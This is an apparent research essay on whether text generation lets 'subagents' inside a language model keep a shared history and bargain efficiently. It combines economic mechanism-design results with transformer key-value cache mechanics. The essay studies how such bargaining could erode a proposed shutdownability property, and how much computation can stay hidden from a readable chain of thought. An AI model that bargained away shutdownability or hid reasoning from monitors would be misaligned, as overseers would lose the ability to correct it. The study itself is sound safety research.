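# Whether text generation gives the internal parts of a language model a history to act on

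## What is the question, and why does it arise?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. People who attribute aims to such a model usually speak of it as one thing with one set of aims. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) instead treats a mind as a crowd of simpler parts, and some AI safety researchers now think about trained networks in the same way. They use the word "subagents" for patterns within a model that behave as if they had aims of their own. Nobody has settled whether real models contain subagents. If they do, the subagents need some way to resolve their differences, and economists know a good deal about when parties with different aims can do that without waste.

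*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes two friends who share a pizza and get a few random offers to change its topping. Either friend can veto a change. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, one ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, while the other ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. If they have mushroom, the first friend vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, the second vetoes pepperoni. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

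The friends can change this with a contract under which each gives up one veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that anchovy turns up exactly as often as before, while mushroom turns up less often and pepperoni more often, which suits both. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subagents have a reason to keep signing contracts like this until the group behaves as a single agent with one consistent score for every outcome. That would be a problem for Elliot Thornley's proposal to use gaps of this kind in a system's preferences to build AI that people can shut down. If subagents can bargain the gaps away, the proposal needs a way to stop them.

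Wentworth and Lorell allow for one exception, that the bargaining might break down. In the pizza case, the friends know each other's rankings. Bargainers often have to guess them, and economic theory then gives less reason to expect a deal.

### Private information and a single bargain

In economics, private information is a fact about one party's values or costs that the other parties cannot observe. An outcome is efficient if it realises every available gain. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) asked whether any set of bargaining rules could guarantee efficiency between a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to themselves but has only a probability distribution for what it is worth to the other. Either can refuse to take part if, given their own value, they expect to lose by it, and no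 outsider contributes money.

If the two values are independent, the ranges they might fall in overlap, and every value within each range is possible, then no rules can make the trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more. This holds for haggling, sealed offers, arbitration and any other procedure, because every equilibrium of every bargaining game has an equivalent scheme in which both parties report their values honestly to a go-between. Ruling out these schemes therefore rules out the rest.

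In the simplest case, the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost half the time, by an average of 1/3, so perfect trading would yield an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 per encounter.

Under rules that trade whenever *v* exceeds *c*, a seller with cost *c* sells with probability 1 − *c*. She could always pretend to a higher cost, so the rules must leave her enough profit to make honesty worth her while. That profit is at least the area under the curve of selling probabilities, from her own cost up to the highest possible one:

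∫ from *c* to 1 of (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *c*)²/2

The seller's minimum profit averages 1/6 over all costs. The buyer's profit is at least *v*²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they must therefore receive at least 1/3 on average, but the trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at least another 1/6. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, calls the profit people earn from private knowledge informational rents, and explains the theorem by saying that under efficiency these rents add up to more than the whole gain from trade.

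Without the outsider, some gains from trade are lost. The crudest remedy is to post a price of 1/2 and trade only if both sides agree. Neither side then has a reason to lie. A sale happens only when *c* is below 1/2 and *v* is above it, which is a quarter of the time, and the average gap between them in those cases is 1/2.

The best one-shot rules do somewhat better. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that under these rules the seller and buyer trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. They can achieve this by each writing down a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had already found an equilibrium of this game, in which the seller writes 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer writes 2*v*/3 + 1/12. So a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and a deal worth 0.2 falls through even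 though neither has made a mistake.

| Rules | Trade happens when | Chance of trade | Average gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trading (needs a subsidy of 1/6) | *v* > *c* | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *v* > 1/2 > *c* | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Best one-shot rules, no subsidy | *v* ≥ *c* + 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | about 84% |

The theorem is easy to over-apply. Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give an exception in which a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3 can trade efficiently at a price of 2. McAfee describes another exception, when the parties' private information is correlated, because well-designed charges can then take back nearly all of the rents. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that each party's satisfaction rises linearly with money and find that efficient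 trade is sometimes possible.

These last two exceptions matter for a neural network because its parts all work from the same prompt, so their information is probably far from independent, and it is not obvious what they would use as money. The theorem gives a reason to stop assuming that subagents would bargain well, but it does not prove that they would bargain badly.

Taking longer over a single trade does not help, because the losses from delay cancel out the gains from the extra trades. Repeating the trade can help. *Ready to trade?* (Garrett 2016) explains that several later papers achieve full efficiency when the parties trade repeatedly, care enough about the future and have values that change over time, because the promise of future gains can reward them for taking part.

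Shopkeepers and customers plainly meet more than once, but it is much less clear whether parts of a neural network do. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contrasts language models with brains. Brains have recurrent loops that return activity to the regions it came from, whereas in a single pass through a language model, information goes up through the layers once and never comes back down. The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a broader complaint about chatbots: "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event." *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes this line and disputes what Birch infers from it. A part that runs, passes on a vector and keeps nothing would seem to have no history with any other part. Whether this description is right depends on how the network produces text.

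### How a transformer generates text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than which token is there. It then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020), each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in.

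*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the stream's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token.

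Most of this work goes on separately at each position. Attention is the exception. An attention layer contains a number of heads, small units that run side by side, and the job of a head is to move information from the residual stream at one position to the residual stream at another. For each position the head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all shorter vectors. It compares the query at the current position *t* with the keys at every position up to and including *t*, turns the matches into weights α that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

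*o*ₜ = Σ αₜⱼ *v*ⱼ, for *j* from 1 to *t*

If the prompt is "The capital of France is", an attention head at the position of "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and so copy the information that later layers need to give "Paris" a high score.

The attention formula uses the keys and values of all positions so far but only the current position's query, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out. Software can therefore store the old keys and values in a key-value cache and discard the old queries. No position can attend to a later one, so nothing that comes later can change an entry in the cache. *Swarm* (2026) gives this as the reason why recomputing the entries at every step would be wasteful. For long texts, the cache can take up more memory than the model's weights.

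To generate text, the network first processes the whole prompt and fills the cache with its keys and values. It then produces new tokens one by one. A token step is one pass through the network that ends in the choice of one token, which the software adds to the text. The next token step takes that token as its input, attends to everything in the cache and appends its own keys and values. This continues until the model produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit. The whole run, from the prompt to the stop, is called a rollout. Many current models spend much of a rollout on a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer and generates in the same way as any other text.

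Earlier computation can thus affect later computation by two routes. The internal route is attention over the stored keys and values. The text route is the written tokens, since the token produced at one step becomes input to the next.

### Why the question concerns a single rollout

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that fix what each head and layer computes, and these don't change during a rollout. A component (a part of the network such as a head, layer or circuit) is therefore the same function at every token step. In an answer of 5,000 tokens, each head runs 5,000 times, and none of those runs changes it or leaves anything stored inside it. If its output at step 4,000 differs from its output at step 40, the difference has to come from its input, which can include traces of what the rest of the network did in between.

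Once the rollout ends, the software normally discards the activations, which are the vectors the network computed during it. However, *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes widely used serving systems that keep the key-value cache after a request finishes and delete the least recently used parts when memory runs short. OpenAI keeps cache entries for its recent models for at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours at a higher price, but not indefinitely.

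None of this carries memory from one rollout to an unrelated one. A later request can reuse a stored entry only if its text matches the earlier text from the first token through that entry's position. Given the same text and weights, the network would have computed the same keys and values, so the stored copy saves time but adds no information.

The boundary between rollouts is a little less clear for coding agents. Such an agent works through a task in many separate requests, and each request includes the log of what happened before, so the output of one rollout becomes part of the prompt for the next. Fan and colleagues analysed 665,186 requests from 8,041 sessions and found a median input of about 132,000 tokens. But the agent still passes only text, and any cached activations that match it, from one request to the next.

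If the parts of a model have a shared past that they can respond to, the place to look for it is within a single rollout. In the economic theory, a history is what a party can observe of past conduct when it acts. The question is whether text generation gives the parts of a model such a history to act on. Later token steps would need access to what particular parts did earlier, and trained models would have to use that access in a way that could support the efficiency of repeated trade.

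"Part" here can mean an attention head or a subagent. The same attention head is used at every token step, but there is little reason to think it wants anything. A subagent would want something, but we don't know whether the same subagent would still be there a thousand tokens later.

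## What must a history provide for repetition to restore efficiency?

A seller who overstates her cost in a single bargain risks losing only that sale, but one who expects to meet the same buyer again has more to lose. Economists have worked out how much more she must have to lose for trade to be efficient. Their answers differ in what someone has to remember from round to round and in how much outside help the traders need.

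### How much the future has to be worth

Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, give an exact condition for efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised trade over many rounds. As in the one-shot theorem, the buyer's values are independent of the seller's costs. Both parties weigh the future with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A gain in the next round counts δ times as much as the same gain now, a gain two rounds away counts δ² times as much, and so on. Let *Y* be the average gain per round from perfect trading, weighted in this way:

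*Y* = (1 − δ) × Σ δᵗ max(*v*ₜ − *c*ₜ, 0), for *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

Before trading starts, each party knows its own first value and so has its own estimate of *Y*. A buyer who starts with a low value expects less than one who starts with a high value. Take the most pessimistic estimate that any buyer could hold, and the most pessimistic that any seller could hold. Under mild technical assumptions, efficient trade is possible if and only if

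lowest buyer's estimate + lowest seller's estimate ≥ E[*Y*]

where E[*Y*] is the estimate of someone who knows neither party's starting value.

The condition comes from the cost of making honesty the best policy. One way to do this is to give each party the whole gain from every trade, so the buyer pays only the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's full value. A lie can then only prevent a good trade or cause a bad one, because it can't improve the liar's own price. But whoever runs the scheme pays out every gain twice and is left short by E[*Y*]. They can recover the money with entry fees. The parties already know their starting values when they decide whether to join, so the highest fee that every buyer will accept is what the most pessimistic buyer expects to gain, and likewise for sellers. The scheme pays for itself if the two fees cover E[*Y*]. Skrzypacz and Toikka prove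 that no other scheme does better, and that any shortfall is the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

In the earlier example, costs and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a cost of 1 both expect no gain from a single round. The fees therefore raise nothing, and the shortfall is all of E[*Y*], the subsidy of 1/6 in the one-shot table.

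Now let the parties trade in an endless series of rounds, with new and unrelated values each time. A buyer who starts at 0 misses out on the present round, but from the next round on her prospects are as good as anyone's. Her estimate is therefore δ/6. The most pessimistic seller's estimate is also δ/6, and the condition becomes

δ/6 + δ/6 ≥ 1/6, or δ ≥ 1/2

The 1/6 cancels, so the threshold is the same for other distributions as long as both parties' values cover the same range.

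Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, had already found this threshold by a different route, with a fee in every round instead of one at the start. In the same example, each party again receives the whole gain from each trade and pays 1/12 per round whether or not they trade. That leaves each of them 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 in an average round. In a round without trade, they pay 1/12 for nothing. A party that refuses to pay ends the trading for good, and so gives up a future worth

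1/12 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1/12 × δ/(1 − δ)

This is at least as large as the fee exactly when δ is at least 1/2. The terms are the same in every round, and the only thing the traders need to know about the past is whether anyone has refused to pay.

Larger groups need more patience. Skrzypacz and Toikka extend their condition to *n* parties who make joint decisions, where the pessimistic estimates must add up to at least *n* − 1 times the expected gain. If values change completely each round, and a strong enough objection from any one party makes it best for the group to do nothing that round, each pessimistic estimate is δ times the expected gain. The discount factor δ must then be at least (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 2/3 for three parties and 0.9 for ten. These higher thresholds are the relevant ones for anyone who pictures a network as a crowd of subagents.

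Patience is not always enough, however. In one of Skrzypacz and Toikka's examples, each party privately knows whether its own values tend to be high or low. The worst-placed buyer starts with a value of 0 and knows that her later values will tend to be low, so she expects only half the usual gain in each later round. Her estimate is δ/12, and so is the worst-placed seller's. The two estimates add up to δ/6, which is below 1/6 for every discount factor less than 1. Values that persist from round to round raise the threshold for a similar reason, since a bad start then lowers the expected gains in later rounds too.

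### An account of past concessions

Athey and Miller's fees balance the budget only on average. If the seller's cost is 0.4 and the buyer's value is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6, so a banker has to add 0.2. The banker collects a fee of 1/12 from each of them and so loses about 0.03 that round. In a round without trade, the banker keeps both fees, about 0.17. These gains and losses average zero, but their running total varies at random and eventually exceeds any limit. The scheme therefore needs a banker who can cover losses of any size.

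Without a banker, one trader must receive exactly what the other pays. Athey and Miller show that efficiency is then impossible, however patient the traders are, if honesty has to be each trader's best choice whatever the other's value turns out to be. Honesty in this strong sense requires the traders' combined reward, counting both money and future prospects, to rise with the gain from trade. That gain depends on both values together, so adjusting each trader's reward for the other's value can't cancel this variation. But if the budget balances exactly and all future trade is efficient, the combined reward can't vary. In the example, the best the traders can do is to repeat the fixed price of 1/2 for ever, which captures 75% of the gains, the same share as in a single trade.

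This result depends heavily on the strong form of honesty. If honesty only has to be a trader's best choice on average, given what they expect of the other trader, patient traders can be fully efficient without a banker. For values that change completely each round, Skrzypacz and Toikka's conditions again put the threshold at 1/2. The weaker form is safe only if neither trader can learn the other's claim before making their own. Athey and Miller doubt that many real institutions can guarantee this. A transformer might not guarantee it either, because later layers can read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

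Athey and Miller's compromise is a joint account with a limited balance. The traders put up collateral and may draw on the account or pay into it, at no interest, and the balance at the start of a round determines the terms of that round. For a discount factor of 0.67, with values between 0 and 1, the terms are roughly these:

| Balance | When they trade | What happens to the account | Share of rounds |
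|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.77 | only if *v* ≥ 4*c*³ + 1/2 | it never falls | 15.3% |
| 0.77 to 1.99 | whenever *v* > *c* | pays out the gain from trade, takes in 0.22 | 44.9% |
| 1.99 to 2.54 | whenever *v* > *c* | pays out the gain from trade, takes in 0.11 | 35.2% |
| 2.54 to 2.65 | never | pays out 0.22 | 4.6% |

Suppose the balance is 1.5, the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6. The traders make the deal that the best one-shot rules would have missed. The account pays out 0.2 and takes in 0.22, so the balance rises by 0.02. If they had found no trade worth making, it would have risen by 0.22. A run of such rounds carries the balance past 1.99, where the traders pay in only half as much and so recover some of what they gave up earlier.

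A run of large gains has the opposite effect. Each one draws heavily on the account, and if the balance drops below 0.77, the traders have to rebuild it and then trade only when the value exceeds the cost by a wide margin. At a cost of 0.4, for example, the buyer's value must be about 0.76, so the deal at 0.6 falls through, as it would in a single bargain.

Terms are better when the balance is above 1.99 than below it, so a trader close to that line would be tempted to lie to land on the better side. To remove the temptation, the traders make a one-off withdrawal when the balance crosses downward and a one-off deposit when it crosses upward. Each equals the difference in their future prospects, which is about 0.23 at a discount factor of 0.67. At 0.95 the difference is about 2.2, because patient traders care more about later rounds, and the account has to hold up to 7.52.

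With a discount factor of 0.67, this scheme captures 90.1% of the possible gains. At 0.95 it captures 98.9%, and the traders spend only about one round in forty at the extremes where they forgo good trades. Athey and Miller also describe a version that is exactly efficient in this example, but it requires a discount factor of at least 0.93, and at 0.95 its account must be about four times as large.

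The account is a very compressed memory of past concessions. Two pairs of traders with quite different pasts face the same terms if their balances are equal. From one round to the next, the traders need to remember only the balance, which is a single number, and whether anyone has broken the rules.

For the account to serve as a memory, the traders must hold collateral equal to its average balance, which is about ten rounds of average gains at a discount factor of 0.67 and about 26 rounds at 0.95. The banker breaks even on average but has to keep to the terms. The traders also must not collude, because together they could withdraw the maximum in every round and leave the account permanently low.

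### Rationed claims

Fees and accounts both require money, and subagents have no obvious currency. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005; final version 2007) avoid the need for money in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* by limiting how often a party can make each kind of claim.

The longer version by Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) gives a small example. A seller's cost is either 0 or 8 and a buyer's value is either 10 or 2, each with probability 1/2. They should trade unless the cost is 8 and the value is 2, and the price should be halfway between the cost and the value. In a single bargain, an honest seller with a cost of 0 earns 5 from a buyer with a value of 10 and 1 from a buyer with a value of 2, or 3 on average. She lies because claiming a cost of 8 raises her average to 4.5. She then sells only to a buyer with a value of 10, but at a price of 9.

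Now suppose they bargain over four items. The seller must claim a cost of 0 on exactly two of them and 8 on the other two, and the buyer has a matching quota. If her true costs are 0, 0, 8 and 8, she can still claim 8 on an item that costs her 0, which gains her 1.5 on average. But she then has to claim 0 on an item that costs her 8, and sell it for 5 or 1. She loses 5 on average on that item, whereas she would have earned 0.5 by claiming its true cost. Overall, the swap makes her worse off by 4.

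Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works far more generally. If the decision rule is efficient on average, a party can't gain by swapping its claims between items. The swap would leave the others' average results unchanged, so if the party gained, the rule could have been better for someone at nobody's expense, which means it wasn't efficient.

The quota sometimes forces the seller to lie. If her costs are 0, 0, 0 and 8, she has to misstate one of them. With four items, such a mismatch occurs five times in eight, but the share of forced lies shrinks as the number of items grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, point out that a party with three or more possible values may lie more often than the quota requires, because two lies that each lose the party a little can be better than one that loses a lot. They correct the original bound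 on the number of lies, and the theorem still holds.

The items can also come one after another. A seller with a quota of 50 high-cost claims in 100 rounds has to claim a low cost once she has used them up. Someone must count each party's claims, but nobody has to judge whether any particular claim was true. With enough rounds, and enough patience for that number of rounds, every equilibrium of the scheme comes close to the efficient average. This is unusual, because theorems about repeated games typically show that efficient behaviour is one of many equilibria, most of them wasteful, so a shared history makes efficiency possible without making it likely.

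Jackson and Sonnenschein's voting example is perhaps closer to what subagents would face, since it involves no goods or payments. Two people each favour one of two options, either mildly or strongly. Voting, with a coin toss to break ties, doesn't reveal who cares more, and asking doesn't help because both will say they care a lot. But if there are two such decisions and each person may claim to care strongly about only one, the claims become informative. When the two people disagree and one cares more, a separate vote picks the wrong option half the time, and linking two decisions cuts that to a quarter.

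Whoever runs the scheme has to know how often each party's preferences are really strong, or the quotas will be wrong. They must also reject claims over the quota and carry out the resulting decisions. The parties may be allowed to withdraw from the whole series, but not from single items, because some could profit by lying and then backing out of the deals that turned out badly.

### Who keeps the record, and who enforces it?

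Two parties can sometimes manage without a banker or a referee. *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) studies pairs who track favours with imaginary chips. Each player starts with a certain number and hands one over when they accept a favour. A player with none left gets no more favours until they have done one. The players enforce these rules themselves, because cooperation ends if either is caught breaking them.

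In a class of symmetric games where each player has two possible types, such chips bring the players close to efficiency as the discount factor approaches 1. Olszewski and Safronov also show that the simple version may fail with more than two types. Their companion paper, *Efficient chip strategies in repeated games* (2018), extends the result with more general chip strategies and allows private values to depend on those of the previous round.

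The record can stay small. Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, finds that the number of chips should grow in proportion to 1/√(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore calls for only ten times as many chips.

Here is how the main arrangements compare:

| Arrangement | What someone must remember | Outside help | Efficiency |
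|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, unlimited credit (Athey and Miller) | whether anyone has refused to pay | a banker who can bear any loss | full if δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Exact balance, claims hidden until both are in (Skrzypacz and Toikka) | whether anyone has refused to pay | none, if trading has no end | full if δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Limited account (Athey and Miller) | one balance, and any refusal | a banker with limited funds | 90.1% at δ = 0.67, 98.9% at 0.95 |
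| Quotas (Jackson and Sonnenschein) | each party's remaining claims | a referee | nearly full with many rounds and enough patience |
| Chips (Olszewski and Safronov) | who holds how many chips | none | nearly full as δ approaches 1, in some games |

For more complicated settings, Athey and Segal (2013) construct a scheme in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* that balances its budget while private information changes over time. According to their 2007 draft, the scheme can be self-enforcing if there is no final round and the players are patient enough. But Csóka (2021) argues in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* that the scheme's efficient outcome is fragile in several ways, especially with three or more players. Results for two well-behaved traders may therefore be a poor guide to larger groups.

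The weights are the obvious candidate for a referee inside a network. They are fixed during a rollout, so no subagent could influence them or change the rules partway through. Training could in principle have produced circuitry that reads a count of past concessions and uses it to settle the next conflict, though nothing in the economics makes that likely. The count itself would have to be in the stored keys and values or in the text, because fixed weights could not hold it.

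A banker is harder to imagine, because it would need a stock of something that every subagent values and that it could withhold now and hand out later. The closest candidate is influence over the output. A subagent that yielded on one sentence might get more say over a later one, though this looks more like chips or quotas than a line of credit.

Arrangements without payments risk leaving one member in control. *From Equals to Despots*, by Carrasco and Fuchs, considers a group that must repeatedly choose a joint action when each member privately knows which action they prefer. Very patient members can come close to the ideal average result. But under the best scheme, the group eventually chooses one member's favourite action every time, because members have only future influence to trade. Someone who saw the group only at that stage might mistake it for a single agent.

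The parties may need to see very little. Skrzypacz and Toikka compare public schemes, in which everyone sees all claims and payments, with "blind" mechanisms, in which each party knows only its own values and claims and whether trade took place. It never learns what the other claimed or what anyone was paid. The same inequality determines whether efficiency is possible in both cases. The rules of a blind mechanism can still depend on everything the parties have claimed, so a mechanism that keeps a record of claims can make up for what the parties don't see.

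This widens the search for a usable history inside a language model. Two components might have one even if one component has no information about what the other did earlier, as long as another part of the computation keeps the count and acts on it.

### The conditions

Taken together, these results give six things to look for in a rollout:

- Lasting parties with separate payoffs. Whoever makes a concession now has to be around to collect later, and has to care about its own gains apart from everyone else's.
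- A record of conduct. It can be as small as a balance or a count of claims. If the parties enforce the rules themselves, it also has to reveal when someone has broken them, and in a larger group it may have to reveal who.
- Conduct that depends on the record. A count that nobody acts on gives no one a reason to be honest. Either the parties or the rules have to treat a party differently because of what it did before.
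- A future that counts. Two traders whose values change completely each round need a discount factor of at least 1/2 for full efficiency. Larger groups can need much more, and so can traders whose values persist.
- Private values that change. A party that is badly placed now must have a reasonable chance of being better placed later, or the promise of future trade is worth little to it.
- Enforcement. A banker, a referee or a fixed rule can provide it. Without any of these, the parties need a credible threat to stop cooperating, and there must be enough cooperation still to come for the threat to hurt.

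## What can a component at a later step see of earlier steps?

A component can use a record of past behavior only if it can read that record. In a standard transformer, components in low layers can read much less of the past than those in high layers.

### The visibility rule

Let *e*(*t*) be the vector that the residual stream starts with at token step *t*, which encodes the input token, and let *w*(ℓ, *t*) be whatever layer ℓ adds at that step. The stream that enters layer ℓ is then

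*x*(ℓ, *t*) = *e*(*t*) + *w*(1, *t*) + *w*(2, *t*) + … + *w*(ℓ − 1, *t*)

The attention heads in layer ℓ compute their keys and values from this sum, and the software stores them in the cache. At later steps, the heads in layer ℓ read only layer ℓ's part of the cache. They can therefore read what lower layers added at step *t*, because that was already in the sum. They can't read what their own layer or higher layers added, because those additions came after the keys and values were computed. Lower layers can't pass that information up to them at later steps either, because they can read even less of step *t*.

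In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) state that layer ℓ at step *t* can read the state that layer ℓ′ produced at an earlier step *t*′ only if ℓ′ < ℓ. They call stored activations "depth-frozen" because only higher layers can read them. The top layer's output never enters the cache because there is no higher layer to read it.

A head can read its own earlier keys and values from the cache, but these reflect only the input to the head's layer. They don't record which positions the head attended to or what it added to the residual stream. Those also depended on the head's queries, which the software discards.

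A high layer can influence a lower layer at a later step only through the text, as Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. Each chosen token enters at the bottom of the network at the next step, so every layer can use it.

The restriction exists for training. A training text is complete from the start, so the software can compute layer 1 for all its tokens at once, then layer 2 for all of them, and so on. If layer 1 needed the top layer's result for the previous token, the software would have to process the tokens one at a time. It has to do that during generation anyway, and Wang and colleagues note that the restriction then brings no benefit.

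### Three layers and four tokens

Take a model with three layers that starts from a one-token prompt and runs for four token steps. This is what each layer can read at step 4:

| Reader at step 4 | What layer 1 added at steps 1–3 | What layer 2 added at steps 1–3 | What layer 3 added at steps 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | only its effect on the text | only its effect on the text | only its effect on the text |
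| Layer 2 | stored activations | only its effect on the text | only its effect on the text |
| Layer 3 | stored activations | stored activations | only its effect on the text |

Suppose that at step 1, layer 1 adds a signal that the user sounds annoyed, and layer 3 responds by raising the score of "Sorry". Layers 2 and 3 can read layer 1's signal at every later step. If the software picks "Sorry", every layer can read that word from step 2 onwards. If it picks another word, the model keeps no direct record that layer 3 raised the score of "Sorry".

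A higher layer can read a lower layer's contributions from earlier steps, but not the other way round. Components in the same layer can't read each other's past contributions. So if each component sits in a single layer, no two of them can monitor each other through stored activations.

This is a problem for arrangements that the parties enforce themselves, such as Olszewski and Safronov's chips, where cooperation ends once either player is caught cheating. A component in a high layer could detect directly that one in a low layer had broken a deal, but the low one would have to infer a breach by the high one from the text. Each token depends on everything that raised or lowered its score, and usually on a random draw, so it's weak evidence about any one component.

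Quotas are less affected, because only the referee has to read the claims. A referee in a higher layer can read more of the claims, but it has fewer layers above it to influence. In the three-layer model, a referee in layer 3 can read the records of both layers below, but at that step it can influence only the choice of token. A referee in layer 2 could also influence layer 3, but it could read only layer 1's record.

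A layer that can read an earlier contribution may not be able to identify which layer it came from. The residual stream is a sum, so layer 3 receives the contributions of layers 1 and 2 already added together. It can separate them only if the two layers write in recognisably different directions, which the architecture does not require.

One layer can cancel another's signal before it reaches the layers above. If layer 2 cancels layer 1's signal at step 1, layer 3 can't read that signal from step 1 at any later step. Layer 2 still can, because it computed its keys and values for step 1 before the cancellation.

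Subagents might avoid some of these limits, since a subagent can span several layers. If two subagents each have parts in layers 1 and 3, each one's layer 3 part can read what the other's layer 1 part did, so they could monitor each other's early work. But neither could directly read the other's final contribution to the output, which may be the behavior that matters most.

### Keeping a running total

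Pakniyat proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) that later tokens can't change entries stored in the cache. The cache is therefore a reliable record in one respect, because no component can corrupt an earlier entry, but no component can update one either.

To revise a running total, a component has to write a new one, which only the layers above it can read. Suppose layer 1 of a three-layer model writes a total at step 1. Layer 2 can read it at step 2 and write a revised total, and layer 3 can revise that total at step 3. No layer can read layer 3's version at step 4, so the total can't be revised again unless it appears in the text.

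Fan, Lavril and colleagues described this problem early on in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) and built a transformer without it, in which every layer can read a blend of all layers from earlier steps. They compared it with a standard transformer on tasks that require tracking a changing state. In one, the model had to follow a walker through 100 random moves and turns on a small grid. The standard transformer was right 68% of the time and the modified one 100%. In another, the model had to track three variables through 100 lines of simple code. The standard transformer scored 33.7% and the modified one 99.1%. Doubling the standard model from four layers to eight raised its score on the code task only to 47.4%.

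An attention head can read many stored entries at once, so a simple tally doesn't need another layer for each round. Suppose a component in a low layer leaves a mark whenever it reports a strong preference. A head in the next layer that attends equally to all earlier steps will output the share of them that have a mark. A referee needs roughly this share to apply Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas. Athey and Miller's joint account looks harder to keep, because what each round adds depends on the balance so far.

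An exact count can also be hard to learn. In *Turbo Connection*, Tang and Lu (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to judge whether a string of up to 70 binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. It was right 53.78% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Extra layers help a model track updates, and in principle it may not need one for every update. Tirosh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. With eight times the usual training, it could track only six shuffles and did no better than chance by twelve. According to the theory they cite, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of shuffles, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Logarithms grow slowly, so this bound alone doesn't rule out a 96-layer model keeping a long record.

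Writing the total down avoids the problem, because the next step can then read it from the first layer onward. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use this difference between written and hidden results to define a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation that a model can carry out without passing through something readable, such as its chain of thought. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that in a standard transformer this depth is proportional to the number of layers. A chain of hidden updates therefore can't be any longer in a rollout of 5,000 tokens than in one of 500.

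### How much each route can carry

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 can convey at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. It usually conveys much less, because the context makes most tokens fairly predictable.

The internal route is far wider. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, the residual stream has 768 numbers at each position. Each of the 12 layers has 12 heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 64 numbers. The cache therefore holds

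12 × 12 × 2 × 64 = 18,432 numbers per token

GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 numbers at each position, and its 96 layers together store about 2.4 million numbers per token. At 16 bits each, the stored numbers take up about 38 million bits, more than two million times as many as a 17-bit token. Many newer models store less because their heads share keys and values.

These figures greatly overstate what the cache adds, because the weights and the text determine its contents. Anyone with both and enough computing power could recompute it. With the same weights, there can't be more possible caches than possible texts, so the millions of numbers stored for a 100-token text contain at most 1,700 bits of information.

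A component can't rerun the whole network on earlier steps, as layer 3 at step 4 would have to do to recompute what happened at steps 1 to 3. Because a component can do so little computation, a stored result can be much more useful to it than the text from which the result could be derived. This limit also affects what information is private. Someone outside the network who has the text and the weights could in principle work out everything that happens inside it, but in practice components may be unable to work out a great deal about each other.

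A layer can use an intermediate result only if a lower layer has produced it. To name the capital of the country where Mozart was born, a model has to identify Austria first and then Vienna. If it identifies Austria in too high a layer, there may be too few layers left for the second step. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) in which copying the late result back into a lower layer corrected up to 66% of such failures. In those cases, the model had computed the first answer but could not pass it down to the layers that could have used it.

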